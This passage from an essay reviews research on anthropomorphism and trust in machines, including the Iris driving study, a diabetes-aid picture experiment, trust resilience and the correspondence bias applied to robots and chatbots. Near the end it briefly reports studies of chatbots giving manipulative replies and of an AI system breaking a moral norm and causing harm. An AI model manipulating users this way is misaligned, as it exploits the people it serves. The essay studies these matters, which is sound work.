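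Both tendencies can contribute to the same failure, as they may have done on the Royal Majesty. Parasuraman and Miller describe how the ship's GPS antenna cable frayed and the autopilot began estimating the ship's position without correcting for wind and tide. The automation did not display this change prominently. People would have expected a human navigator to report losing the signal, and Parasuraman and Miller suggest that the crew took the lack of a warning to mean that all was well. The crew may also have thought the equipment was very unlikely to fail. Either assumption would have given them less reason to check the ship's position by other means.

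Parasuraman and Miller offered this only as an interpretation, since nobody ran an experiment on the ship. It still shows that people can apply a social expectation to a machine without believing it has feelings or a personality. The crew only had to assume that the equipment would follow the ordinary rule that anyone who notices a serious problem reports it.

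## 2007–2021: machines given human names, voices and faces

After 2007, several teams tested whether people trust a machine because it seems human. They kept the machine's performance the same and added pictures, names, voices or avatars (computer-drawn, human-looking figures). They could draw on a new theory of when people anthropomorphise.

### When people anthropomorphise

Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo published the theory in 2007, and Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo (2010), in *Social Cognition Unbound*, restated it in a short review. They name three factors:

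- Elicited agent knowledge is the knowledge about people that a thing brings to mind. People know more about being human than about being anything else, so they fall back on this knowledge when they meet something unfamiliar.
- Effectance motivation is the need to predict and control one's surroundings. Attributing wishes or plans to a thing gives a person some basis for guessing what it will do next.
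- Sociality motivation is the need for company. People who lack human contact are more likely to look for it in a pet or a machine.

People will more easily think of a robot vacuum cleaner as a creature if its lid has a pair of eyes. If it keeps stopping in odd places, its owners have a reason to look for an explanation and may decide that it dislikes the hall carpet. An owner who lives alone may also talk to it more than an owner with four children would. Since the desire for an explanation and the need for company depend on the user, the same voice or face can affect two people quite differently.

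*Are you looking at me*, an article from Epley's business school, Chicago Booth, describes how people automatically apply their knowledge of humans to other things, and how eyes or a voice are enough to trigger this. Nass and Moon's account of mindless responses is similar, but Epley goes further. He says that seeing a mind in something "may not be mere metaphor", because the brain responds as if it were dealing with another mind. This response is weaker evidence than it seems that people believe the thing has a mind, since a reader's brain may also respond to a character in a novel much as it does to a real person, even though the reader knows the character does not exist.

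Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) reported that people anthropomorphise a thing more when they have a stronger need to make sense of it, for instance because it behaves unpredictably. A machine that fails erratically should therefore seem more human than one that works. Yet failures reduced trust in the simulated milk plant, which suggests that seeing a mind in a machine does not always increase trust. The theory predicts when people will see a mind in a machine, but a researcher needs a further argument to predict whether they will trust it.

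### A doctor's picture on a diabetes aid

Pak, Fink and colleagues (2012), in *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance*, tested one of the simplest human-like cues, a still picture of a person. They asked 45 students and 45 adults aged 64 to 83, none of them diabetic, to imagine that they had recently learned they had type 2 diabetes and to answer 30 questions about managing it. A third of the participants worked alone. The others had a smartphone app that suggested an answer to each question and displayed either a picture of gears or a picture of a smiling young woman dressed as a doctor. The suggestions were the same in both versions.

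The app was right on 20 of the 30 questions and made its first mistake on the eighth, so that people had time to build some trust. Participants could accept a suggestion, reject it, or first look at the other possible answers, which took 30 seconds. After each answer they rated their trust in the app from 1 to 7, and then learned whether they had been right.

Pak and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 1 to 4. Rejecting a suggestion outright scored 1, looking and then rejecting it scored 2, looking and then accepting it scored 3, and accepting it at once scored 4.

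| Group | Picture | Stated trust (1–7) | Reliance (1–4) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Gears | 4.46 | 2.98 | 62% |
| Students | Doctor | 5.40 | 3.29 | 65% |
| Older adults | Gears | 5.20 | 3.09 | 63% |
| Older adults | Doctor | 5.12 | 3.34 | 66% |

The students trusted the app more when it had the doctor's picture, by about 0.9 of a standard deviation. The older adults' stated trust did not change. But both age groups relied more on the app with the doctor, by roughly 0.8 of a standard deviation for the students and 0.7 for the older adults. (The paper prints effect sizes of 0.60 and 0.90 for the trust and reliance results, as shares of the variance. Its test statistics give only about 0.09 and 0.18. The printed numbers are what one would get for statistical power, so someone probably copied the wrong column.)

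Pak and colleagues suggest that the picture increased trust, trust increased reliance, and reliance led to better and faster answers. The older adults don't fit this explanation, since they relied more on the app without saying that they trusted it more. People with an app did better than people without one, who got about half the questions right, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the two versions of the app. In their discussion, Pak and colleagues credit the doctor's picture with faster answers at both ages, although the difference in time between the two versions was not significant either.

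The doctor's picture seems to have made people more willing to accept suggestions in general, without improving their calibration. People who saw it scored 65 and 66 percent, while accepting every suggestion would have scored 67 percent, even though the text on the screen contained all the information they needed to answer correctly. Pak and colleagues did not report separately how often people accepted right and wrong suggestions, but if the picture had helped people tell good advice from bad, they should have scored clearly higher with it. Pak and colleagues recommend human-like design for aids that are reasonably reliable and that people use too little. This is sensible, but the same picture might also make people more willing to accept suggestions from a worse app.

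The picture also showed a doctor, not just a person. People may have relied on the app because the picture suggested medical expertise, much as viewers preferred programmes on a "specialist" television set. Testing a picture of a smiling person in ordinary clothes would have separated the effect of seeing a person from the effect of seeing a doctor.

Another possibility is that participants agreed with the friendly face because they thought the experimenter wanted them to. Pak and colleagues reject this because participants who saw the gears were under the same pressure. Their argument is not quite convincing, since a smiling face may add pressure of its own: disagreeing with a person is less comfortable than disagreeing with a set of gears. Participants also rated the app on the same computer that displayed it, as the Stanford students had done when they rated their computer teacher so favourably.

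### A car called Iris

In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley argue that seeing a mind in a machine might increase trust because people associate thinking with competence. A patient prefers a thoughtful doctor to a thoughtless one, and a passenger prefers a taxi driver who is paying attention. People should therefore expect a machine to do its job better if it seems to think. Waytz and colleagues mean trust in a machine's competence, not in its goodwill. By the same argument, a military robot that seems able to plan should seem more lethal to people.

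They tested this with 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car. A second group had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter told them what it could do, when to use these features and what was about to happen. A third group had the same car, but it was named Iris and given a female identity and a recorded human voice, which read nearly the same script in place of the experimenter. Everyone drove for about six minutes and answered questions about the car. Then they drove a second course, where another car pulled out and hit them. The researchers had made the accident practically unavoidable and clearly the other driver's fault.

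All the scores in the table except perceived mind are standardised, so zero is roughly the average for everyone in the experiment.

| Measure | Ordinary car | Self-driving car | Self-driving car called Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived mind (0–10) | 2.63 | 5.86 | 7.30 |
| Stated trust | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Calmness in the accident | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 |
| Liking | −0.49 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Blame for the accident | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.11 |

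Waytz and colleagues concluded that human-like features increased trust. On their combined measure, people trusted Iris more than the plain self-driving car by 0.48 of a standard deviation. This measure combines eight questions with two physical signs of calmness, the change in heart rate after the crash and how startled the person looked on video. The two self-driving cars did not differ significantly on the questions alone (p = 0.14, corresponding to an effect of about 0.3). The difference in calmness was larger, at 0.68. Calmness makes up a fifth of the combined measure but accounts for nearly half of the gap.

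The experiment therefore shows an effect on trust only if staying calm in a crash is a sign of trust. It may be, since a passenger who trusts the driver has less reason to tense up. But a familiar voice might also soothe people who have no opinion of the car's driving. Heart rate and startle correlated at only 0.28, so even these two responses did not measure quite the same thing.

The experiment did not measure reliance. Participants switched the self-driving features on and off with buttons on the steering wheel, and a record of the button presses would have been a good measure, but Waytz and colleagues did not report one. People looked away from the road less than 3 percent of the time in both self-driving cars, so Iris evidently did not make them stop watching, at least in the first quarter of an hour.

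Waytz and colleagues also report that perceived mind statistically explained the differences in trust between the three cars. But they measured perceived mind by asking how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. An engineer could answer all of these questions about a car's cameras and software without believing that it has a mind. A person who thinks that a car senses and anticipates well will also expect it to drive safely, so ratings of mind and trust would be correlated even if no one thought the car had a mind. The analysis also included the ordinary car, which could not drive itself, so much of the link between perceived mind and trust may come from whether the car drove itself.

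People blamed Iris for the accident 0.44 standard deviations less than they blamed the plain self-driving car. The measure included blame placed on the car's designers and manufacturer, and General Motors was one of the study's funders. The lower blame was more accurate, because the other driver had caused the crash. Waytz and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment cannot show what would have happened if the car had been at fault. If users also excuse a talking car's own mistakes, they will be slow to notice that it drives badly.

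### Trust resilience

In *Almost Human*, de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) reported three experiments in which people received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. By contrast, participants never saw Iris make a mistake, and the diabetes app made mistakes at a steady rate.

People lost trust more slowly in the more human-like advisers. De Visser and colleagues call this resistance to a breakdown in trust "trust resilience". The difference between advisers was greater when people were more uncertain. It largely disappeared when the researchers gave the advisers human-like ways to repair trust, as a person might by apologizing for a mistake.

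The effect of uncertainty makes sense, because people who can't check the advice themselves have to rely more on what they assume about the adviser. The effect of repair suggests that an adviser's appearance matters less once the adviser behaves like a human. A plain computer that responds well to its own errors may keep about as much trust as an avatar does.

Trust resilience can help or harm. In an example with invented numbers, a person gets advice in batches of ten, and nine pieces in each batch are normally right. Her trust in the adviser starts at 0.90, and she stops using it if her trust drops below 0.80. A fault then reduces the advice to five right out of ten. After each batch, her trust moves towards the adviser's current accuracy, closing 30 percent of the gap if the adviser is a plain computer and 10 percent if it is an avatar.

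| Batches since the fault began | Trust in the computer | Trust in the avatar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.79 |

Resilience helps if the fault lasts for only one batch, because the user of the avatar carries on and soon gets good advice again. The user of the computer gives up on it just before it recovers and may never find out that it has. If the fault is permanent, resilience does harm. The user of the computer stops after one batch, while the user of the avatar continues for two more and follows about ten more pieces of bad advice.

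When the errors begin, neither the user with an avatar nor the user without one knows whether the fault will clear up by itself. A sensible user would consider how often such faults do, and an avatar's face doesn't affect that if the same software produces the advice. The user with the avatar still treats the software with patience that might be appropriate for a tired colleague.

In de Visser and colleagues' experiments, the advice kept getting worse, so because people lost trust in the human-like advisers more slowly, their trust eventually matched the advisers' reliability less well. But if people overreact to a computer's first few errors and trust it less than it deserves, losing trust more slowly could keep their trust closer to the right level for a while.

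A simpler explanation for the same pattern is that trust in the computer may start higher, because people often expect computers to be nearly perfect, as Dzindolet's students did with the contrast detector. If trust in both advisers ends at the same low level, trust in the computer has fallen further, even though people were no more patient with the avatar. To rule this out, researchers need to compare where trust ends up as well as how far it falls.

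An attempt to replicate the finding mostly failed. In *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, 60 participants guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with help from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. They guessed alone, saw the agent's recommendation, rated their trust and then gave a final answer. The share of correct recommendations fell from 100 percent to 67.5, 50 and then zero. The decline in trust varied by agent, but the researchers found little evidence that any of them was resilient.

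This does not refute the original result. If the researchers spread the words evenly, participants had only about six for each agent at each level of reliability, which makes it hard to tell a slow decline from a fast one. Each participant also worked with all four agents, and after seeing one or two fail, they may have expected the others to fail too. But designers have weak grounds for hoping that a face will protect a product's reputation after a failure.

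### Looks and influence

Trust ratings also did not match reliance in a study of memory. In *Do not fear your robot overlords*, people watched a video of a crime and then read a misleading witness statement supposedly prepared by a robot. The robot looked human, mechanical or like a mixture of the two. In both experiments, its appearance made no difference to how far the statement misled people, even when the researchers drew attention to how much people trusted the source.

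The researchers had expected the opposite, because robots that look almost human tend to make people uneasy. They concluded that people may dislike or distrust a robot and still believe what it tells them. Among Pak's older adults, by contrast, the doctor's picture changed what they did but not how much they said they trusted the app. A rating of how trustworthy a robot looks is therefore a poor guide to whether people will accept its information.

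Participants may have hardly thought about the robot while they were reading. A written statement looks the same whoever prepared it, and people can take in a detail without asking where it came from. Appearance might matter more when a robot is present and speaks for itself, but *Interactions with Pseudo Sapiens*, a Lund University thesis that used videos of such agents, gives some reason to doubt this. Its findings suggest that users are less likely to base trust on an agent's human-like looks or behaviour than on its performance. Users also attributed much the same kind of mind to all the agents, whatever they looked like, and distinguished it from a human or animal mind. However, people watching a video have nothing at stake, so this is evidence about impressions more than about trust as Lee and See define it.

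### Combining the experiments

A single experiment with 15 or 30 people in a group can easily exaggerate an effect, so pooling many experiments is useful. Pak and colleagues describe a 2007 meta-analysis in which Yee and others statistically combined the results of 25 studies comparing computer interfaces with and without a human-like face.

| Outcome | Pooled correlation with having a face | Share of variance |
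|---|---|---|
| What people said about the interface | 0.16 | 2.6% |
| How well people performed | 0.09 | 0.8% |

A correlation of 0.16 corresponds to a difference of about a third of a standard deviation between people with and without a face on the screen. The students in the diabetes experiment differed by almost three times as much. (Pak and colleagues give the share for performance as 0.008 percent, but squaring 0.09 gives 0.8 percent.)

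Pak and colleagues argue that the pooled figures may understate the effect in particular cases because they average over very different tasks. They cite a 2008 experiment by Gong, in which people responded more socially the more human an interface looked, most clearly in tasks open to social influence. A face may therefore matter a good deal to someone deciding whether to take medical advice, even if it does nothing for someone searching a website. The effect can also be negative. In a 1999 study by Bengtsson and others, people made decisions with a computer partner and rated the more human-like versions worse on qualities such as likability and truthfulness.

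In *A meta-analysis of factors affecting trust in human-robot interaction* (2011), Hancock and colleagues compared a wider range of influences and found that trust was most strongly associated with features of the robot itself, particularly its performance. This counts against the strong form of the common claim, that people judge machines mainly by what they seem to be rather than what they do.

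The size of an effect depends on how much the experimenters changed, so effect sizes alone do not settle how much weight people give to performance and appearance. A robot that drops half of what it carries will lose far more trust than one that drops nothing, and hardly any picture or name could make as large a difference. If the two robots dropped 3 percent and 5 percent instead, performance might seem unimportant and the picture decisive. The two effects are hard to compare unless they are put on a common scale.

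One way to do that is to measure how much lost reliability a human-like feature can make up for. Researchers could give people a plain robot that succeeds 90 percent of the time and human-like ones that succeed 90, 85, 80 or 75 percent of the time. If people trusted the plain robot and the 80 percent human-like one equally, the feature would make up for 10 percentage points of reliability. Parasuraman and Miller's study of polite and rude automation came close to this design, although the automation's manners also changed how well it helped. In the three experiments with the diabetes app, Iris and the advisers, the human-like and plain versions performed equally well at any given moment. These experiments can show that a human-like feature affects trust, but not that it outweighs a worse record.

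A 2021 meta-analysis by Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch found that human-like design generally improved how people respond to robots, though not for every outcome or every use. Favourable responses include liking a robot or wanting to interact with it. These matter a lot for a companion robot but less for one that hands tools to a mechanic, who needs to know whether it will let go too early.

### Cognitive and emotional trust

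In a 2020 review of research on trust in AI, Ella Glikson and Anita Woolley separated two kinds of trust that many of these experiments had combined. Cognitive trust is a judgment about whether a system is competent and reliable. Emotional trust comes from feelings towards the system, such as liking it or feeling at ease. They linked human-likeness mainly to emotional trust and reliability mainly to cognitive trust.

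This helps explain some of the results with Iris. People were not significantly more likely to say they expected her to drive safely, but they were calmer when the other car hit them. The distinction explains less well why they did not like her significantly more than the plain self-driving car, since liking should also be part of emotional trust. The diabetes experiment had only one question about trust after each answer, so it does not show whether a student thought the app was accurate or just felt comfortable with it.

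A driver can calibrate her expectations of a navigation system. If she expects it to choose the right turning 95 times out of 100 and learns that the true figure is 80, she can lower her expectation. She has no equivalent figure for adjusting how comfortable she feels when a calm voice gives the directions. She may accept that the system is often wrong and still not check the road signs.

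## 2018–2026: the correspondence bias tested on robots and chatbots

The experiments with Iris and the diabetes app varied how a machine looked or sounded. Other researchers have asked whether people infer a machine's character from its behavior, even when they know that someone else chose that behavior. Edwards and Edwards tested this with the design that Jones and Harris had used for essays about Castro, but had a robot deliver a speech instead.

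### An assigned speech about marijuana

Edwards and Edwards recruited 267 American adults online and analysed the answers of 231. They excluded people who failed the sound or attention checks. They also excluded opponents of legal medical marijuana, which about nine in ten Americans support, so that a speech in favour would express the popular view for everyone who remained.

Each participant watched a one-minute video in which either a graduate student or Pepper, a humanoid robot, argued for or against legalisation. The two speeches differed only in the words needed to reverse the meaning, and Pepper spoke at the student's pace with similar gestures. Participants read that the speaker had written the speech and had either chosen the side or been assigned it. They then rated what the speaker "truly believes" from 1 (opposes legalisation) to 7 (supports it).

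| Speaker | Side | Rating after speech in favour | Rating after speech against | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Chosen | 5.72 | 3.81 | 1.91 |
| Human | Assigned | 5.31 | 4.00 | 1.31 |
| Robot | Chosen | 5.91 | 2.62 | 3.29 |
| Robot | Assigned | 5.63 | 2.48 | 3.15 |

Participants inferred that both the robot and the human held the views in their assigned speeches, but the difference in inferred attitude between the two sides was more than twice as large for the robot. With chosen and assigned speeches combined, the effect of the speaker's side (partial eta squared, roughly the share of variance it explains) was 0.58 for the robot and 0.21 for the human.

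Assigning the side had halved the gap in the Castro experiments. In this experiment, it reduced the gap by about a third for the human and by 4 percent for the robot, and the overall reduction was not statistically significant. With about 29 people in each condition, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Participants were more confident about the robot's attitude than the human's (4.95 against 4.42 out of 7), and they were no less confident when someone had assigned the side.

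Nearly all of the difference between the speakers came from the unpopular speech. Even when the human had freely chosen to argue against legalisation, participants rated that person's attitude only just below the middle of the scale. They may have doubted that a person would hold such a rare opinion, but had no such expectation about a robot. If so, the same speech would change their estimate more for the robot, even if they made the same allowance for the speaker having been assigned a side. This cannot be the whole explanation. If participants had no expectation that the robot would support legalisation, they should have rated it as less supportive than the human after the speech in favour, and they did not.

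Participants had to report which side the speaker took, but Edwards and Edwards describe no check that they remembered whether the speaker had chosen that side. Some evidently did, because the choice affected how much they liked the robot. On a combined rating of qualities such as likable, competent and trustworthy, the robot that opposed legalisation scored 3.91 if it had chosen its side and 4.71 if it had not. The human's scores, 4.93 and 5.19, did not differ significantly. Participants thus took into account that the robot's side was assigned when they judged how likable it was, but not when they judged what it believed.

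### Programmed insults and staged failures

Being the target of a robot's behaviour might affect people's judgments more than watching a speech. In *The fundamental attribution error in human-robot interaction*, Horstmann and Krämer had 394 people take an online quiz with the robot Pepper. Participants thought the connection was live, but they were watching recordings. After a short film about soil, they answered ten deliberately difficult questions, such as how big grains of sand are. After every second answer, Pepper either praised them warmly or insulted them, for example by saying it was impressed by how bad they were. Some participants had read that the robot freely decided what to say, and others that a programmer had fixed the feedback in advance and the robot had no choice.

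People held the robot less responsible for feedback that a programmer had supposedly determined (partial eta squared 0.09), though responsibility ratings were low overall, averaging 1.73 on a scale from 1 to 5. But only the tone of the feedback affected how sociable they rated the robot on word pairs such as cold and warm. That effect was very large (0.62) and no smaller when people knew about the programmer. Horstmann and Krämer concluded that people had committed the fundamental attribution error.

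The sociability ratings are weak evidence for that conclusion, because "cold" and "rude" can describe the feedback itself rather than Pepper's character. Horstmann and Krämer accept that the tone probably affected these ratings directly. On a separate set of questions, which included whether Pepper could be a friend, the effect of tone was only 0.02. The responsibility ratings come closer to measuring what people thought caused the behaviour, and people did take the programming into account when giving them.

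Van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019), in *When robots appear to have a mind*, compared robots that seemed unable to do a task with robots that seemed unwilling. They used a theory by the psychologist Weiner, who found that people see effort as within a person's control and ability as outside it. People are therefore annoyed with a student who fails a test after a night of partying, but sympathize with one who tried hard. The researchers showed 63 people videos of Nao, a small humanoid robot, failing at seven tasks. In one version of a task, Nao dropped a toy giraffe on the way to a box, and in the other it gripped the toy properly and then threw it away.

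| Rating (1–5) | Robot seemed unable | Robot seemed unwilling |
|---|---|---|
| Agency (control and own decisions) | 2.12 | 2.80 |
| Blame | 1.55 | 2.04 |
| Disappointment | 1.18 | 1.53 |

All three differences were statistically significant. But participants were no angrier with the unwilling robot and no less ready to help it or let it try again. In about 35 percent of their answers, they rejected the human description entirely by choosing "not at all."

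Viewers also found the robot less predictable when it threw the giraffe than when it dropped it. When van der Woerdt and Haselager controlled for how predictable the robot seemed, the differences in blame and disappointment disappeared, and the difference in agency shrank. Surprise may therefore explain much of what looked like a judgment about effort. Because the videos gave viewers no outside cause for the failure, they show how people interpret a robot's failure but not whether people ignore an outside cause they know about.

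People may blame a robot more readily when they have lost something. Van der Woerdt and Haselager describe a 2012 experiment by Kahn and others in which a robot misjudged participants' performance in a game and cost them a $20 prize. Sixty-five percent of the participants held the robot morally accountable to some degree.

### Whether the inference is a mistake

The correspondence bias is an error only if the behaviour provides no evidence about the disposition. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) argue in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”* that people's behaviour almost always provides some. If a light bulb stays off during a power cut, that is no evidence of a faulty bulb, because the power cut guarantees the result. An instruction to write an essay makes compliance much less certain. In Sherman's study, fewer than 70 percent of students complied when told to support a controversial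 school policy.

Walker and colleagues treat the chance of an act as the sum of two influences, the situation and the person's disposition. Suppose 73 percent of museum visitors would donate when nobody is looking, and 92 percent would when an attendant is watching. A donation made while the attendant watches is weaker evidence of generosity, but still some evidence, because the least generous visitors would give nothing either way. Walker and colleagues cite a 1995 repetition of the Castro study in which Morris and Larrick also asked readers how likely supporters and opponents of Castro were to write such an essay. The readers' judgments of the writer were consistent with those estimates.

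This defence works less well for a robot that plays a fixed script. The script fully determines the speech, so the speech is no evidence of what the robot would have argued otherwise. But the robot may also have no hidden attitude for participants to get wrong. Asking what a robot "truly believes" presupposes that it believes something, and participants had no way to say on the seven-point scale that it does not. Someone who chose 4 might have meant that the robot was neutral, that she could not tell, or that the question made no sense.

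Edwards and Edwards hesitate to call their result an error because participants may have treated the robot's programming as its disposition. A person can argue for one side and privately prefer the other, but a robot may seem to have no private preferences behind what it does. On this view, participants relied so completely on the programming that "it believes this" meant little more than "this is what it does". Edwards and Edwards compare this with behaviourism, the approach in psychology that describes minds in terms of behaviour alone.

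Their suggestion explains why assignment made so little difference for the robot, and why participants were so confident. It also fits a finding they cite from Thellman and others that people, when asked directly, consider goals and dispositions a less plausible cause of a robot's behaviour than of a human's. It fits the likability ratings less well. If a robot only follows its programming, "choosing" a side should mean nothing, yet participants liked the robot less when it had chosen the unpopular one. Perhaps some participants saw the robot this way and others did not.

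The ratings alone cannot settle this, just as an operator's remark that a controller "wants" to run hot does not show what the operator believes. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, draws similar distinctions among people who call chatbots conscious. Some may be pretending, while others believe it, sometimes to the point of delusion. A better test would ask participants what the robot will say tomorrow if a new owner assigns it the opposite side. Participants who equate the robot's attitude with its programming should expect an equally sincere speech for the other side, while those who attribute a lasting attitude to it should expect a half-hearted one.

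The inference can also be judged by how well it predicts behaviour, regardless of whether machines have beliefs. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (2026) found that 2 of the 22 works it examined draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett and treat a chatbot's beliefs as a "useful fiction" for predicting its behaviour. The fiction stops being useful when it leads people to expect the wrong behaviour. For example, a user who infers from one conversation that a chatbot opposes nuclear power has made a mistake if it argues for nuclear power in the next one.

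### Praise from a chatbot

Current chatbots run on large language models, AI systems trained on text to produce language. Unlike a robot's script, an instruction to the model usually does not fix every word of the reply. The company that offers the chatbot, called the operator, can give the model instructions that users do not see. The user adds a prompt, and the model's training affects how it responds to both.

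Suppose a shopper asks a chatbot about a coffee machine. Before it replies, she thinks there is a 0.5 chance that it favours this machine by default, meaning that it would recommend the machine over similar ones without being told to. The chatbot then praises the machine. If she knows that the operator ordered the praise and that the chatbot always obeys, her estimate should stay at 0.5, because the chatbot would have praised the machine whatever its default.

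Now suppose she assumes that a chatbot that favours the machine is four times as likely to give the praise as one that doesn't. Her odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, so her probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8. That increase is the correspondence bias in this example. The table applies the same calculation to other cases, again with invented numbers.

| What the shopper knows and sees | Chance of seeing it if the chatbot favours the machine | Chance if it does not | Estimate afterwards |
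|---|---|---|---|
| Praise, ordered by the operator and certain | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Praise, with no instruction | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Praise, with an even chance of a hidden instruction | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Praise, under an instruction the chatbot sometimes ignores | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| No praise, despite the same instruction | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The third row is probably the most realistic, since shoppers rarely know what the operator has told the chatbot. A shopper who raises her estimate to 0.6 has reasoned correctly from what she knows, even if the operator did give an instruction. If she raises it to 0.8, she has forgotten that there might be an instruction. The last two rows resemble the case Walker and colleagues make for people. When an instruction does not guarantee obedience, following it still reveals a little, though less than ignoring it would.

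Praise can be weak evidence even when the chatbot hasn't been instructed to give it. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, chatbots summarising product reviews tend to make them more positive, and customers were 32 percent more likely to buy a product after reading such a summary than after reading the original review. If a chatbot praises 90 percent of the coffee machines it favours and 80 percent of the rest, praise should raise the shopper's estimate of the probability that it favours this one only from 0.50 to 0.53. She may mistake the chatbot's general positivity for a preference for this machine.

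Her conclusion also depends on what she means by "the chatbot". If she returns to the same shop next week, the operator's instruction will probably still be in place, so she can expect the same praise. She would be wrong to expect it from another company's chatbot that runs on the same model. Instructed praise also shows that the model follows operators' instructions. Walker and colleagues cite a similar argument by Sabini and others that the Castro essays might reveal a writer's need to please the experimenter.

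Training is harder to classify. It is more like a person's upbringing than like a debate adviser's assignment, because a model carries the effects of its training into every service that uses it. People don't usually discount a friend's opinions because she got them from her parents. A user might still count training as part of the situation, because the developer chose it and the model did not. But if having an outside cause ruled out a disposition, no model could have one, and hardly any person could either.

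### How stable a model's leanings are

A user can reasonably infer a disposition from one conversation only if the model behaves similarly in others. Much of the evidence on this concerns political opinions. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* describes an experiment with 299 Democrats and Republicans. Jillian Fisher and her colleagues used three versions of a model, making one liberal and another conservative with hidden instructions. A participant who talked only to the conservative version and concluded that the model was conservative would have been wrong about the other two.

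Models also seem to lean politically without being instructed to. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes an experiment in which people read either a Wikipedia summary or one that a chatbot wrote without political instructions. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), readers' average opinion was 3.47 after Wikipedia and 3.57 after the chatbot. The researchers took the difference as a sign of an underlying liberal bias. The difference is small, and it measures the model's leaning only through its effect on readers.

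Another team had models describe political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations and then rate how favourable the descriptions were. PsyPost's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* reports that the models' political leanings tended to follow those of their developers. If so, two chatbots could differ consistently even without instructions from an operator, and a user who noticed the difference would be right.

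These results are compatible, because a model can have a default leaning that disappears when an operator writes one sentence. Assigning a model a role can also change its behaviour. *Artificial intelligence chatbots adopt human power dynamics and social biases in conversations* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which models assigned different professional roles behaved according to the hierarchy, for instance by deferring to authority.

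Users can also change a chatbot's behaviour without meaning to. Scientific American reports an experiment in which people who expected a caring chatbot had a more positive interaction than those who expected one with bad intentions. Everyone used the same chatbot, but it responded differently depending on what they assumed about it. A suspicious user may write curt prompts, get curt replies, and take the replies as proof that she was right, without noticing that her own prompts were part of the situation that produced them.

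Some users do notice when a chatbot's opinion changes. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people discussed an issue with a chatbot that was supposed to oppose their view. Two complained that it changed its position, one after questioning it only once, and thought it less reliable because they had expected a stable opinion. Three others found the same kind of chatbot pushy or rigid.

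Researchers could measure stability directly by giving several models the same questions under many different instructions and calculating how much of the variation in the answers depends on the model and how much on the instructions. The political studies used different models and measures, so their results cannot be combined to calculate this. But they suggest that one conversation is poor evidence of how a model will behave under another operator.

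### Blame and character in chatbot experiments

Very few researchers seem to have tested the correspondence bias on chatbots directly, by having a chatbot argue for an assigned side and asking people which side it favours. More have studied blame. In the first experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people judged a harmful outcome that an AI system and its user had both contributed to. They gave the AI higher ratings than the user for causing the outcome (80.4 against 42.2) and for blame (78.4 against 45).

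This may not be overattribution to the machine, because a person who did what the AI did might have received just as much blame. The user had made an innocuous request, while the AI had broken a moral norm, so the request did not explain the harm in the way that an assigned position explains a speech.

Earlier findings on blame are mixed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes one experiment in which people attributed more wrongness to an AI after a moral violation, but no more to the organisation, programmers or users behind it. It also cites two studies of cars with a human and an automated driver. People blamed the automated driver less in one study, where both drivers had made a mistake, and more in the other. People think humans should pay for the harm, and expect developers to pay more than users, so blaming a machine need not mean overlooking the people who built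 it.

When people explain a chatbot's bad behaviour in their own words, many mention its situation. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), some participants blamed the programmer, including some who knew little about AI. More experienced users often blamed the person in the conversation for writing a poor prompt. Participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) read manipulative chatbot replies and variously held the company, the model and the user responsible. They were more likely to blame the model or the user when they had missed the manipulation or thought it normal. This would fit the first of Gilbert and Malone's four causes, since people who do not notice a company's influence cannot allow for it.

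People can also give less weight to behavior as evidence of someone's character when a machine may have influenced it. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) found that readers inferred less about a sender's moral character from a message labelled as AI-assisted. They seem to have reasoned that the software may have been responsible for a message's kindness. Readers rarely thought that using AI showed bad character, and often attributed it to the sender's circumstances, such as a lack of time or a sensitive topic.

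Yet people can judge a chatbot's character from a single act. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) found that after an assistant did something immoral, people thought it more capable of doing wrong and less capable of doing good, whether it was a chatbot or a human. According to the paper's title, people judge all AIs for the actions of one. That would be a much broader inference than in Jones and Harris's study, where readers judged only the writer.

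Wording could affect all these results. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) reports that people assign responsibility differently when the AI is the grammatical agent of a sentence. Experimenters may therefore get different answers if they describe the same event as "the chatbot insulted the customer" rather than "the customer received an insulting reply".

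A direct test would be easier to interpret with a chatbot than with a person, because researchers cannot observe a person's real attitude. With a chatbot, they can show participants the operator's instruction and the chatbot's reply, ask what it would say without the instruction, and then run the same question a thousand times without it. If participants predict praise in 80 percent of the runs and the chatbot gives it in 50 percent, they have overestimated its default rate of praise by 30 percentage points.

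## 2022–2026: how human-like language affects trust in AI systems

People can form a view of a chatbot's character, such as that it is kind or opposes nuclear power, without necessarily trusting it more. With earlier machines, such as the diabetes app and the car called Iris, researchers could test the effect on trust by adding a picture, a name or a voice and changing nothing else.

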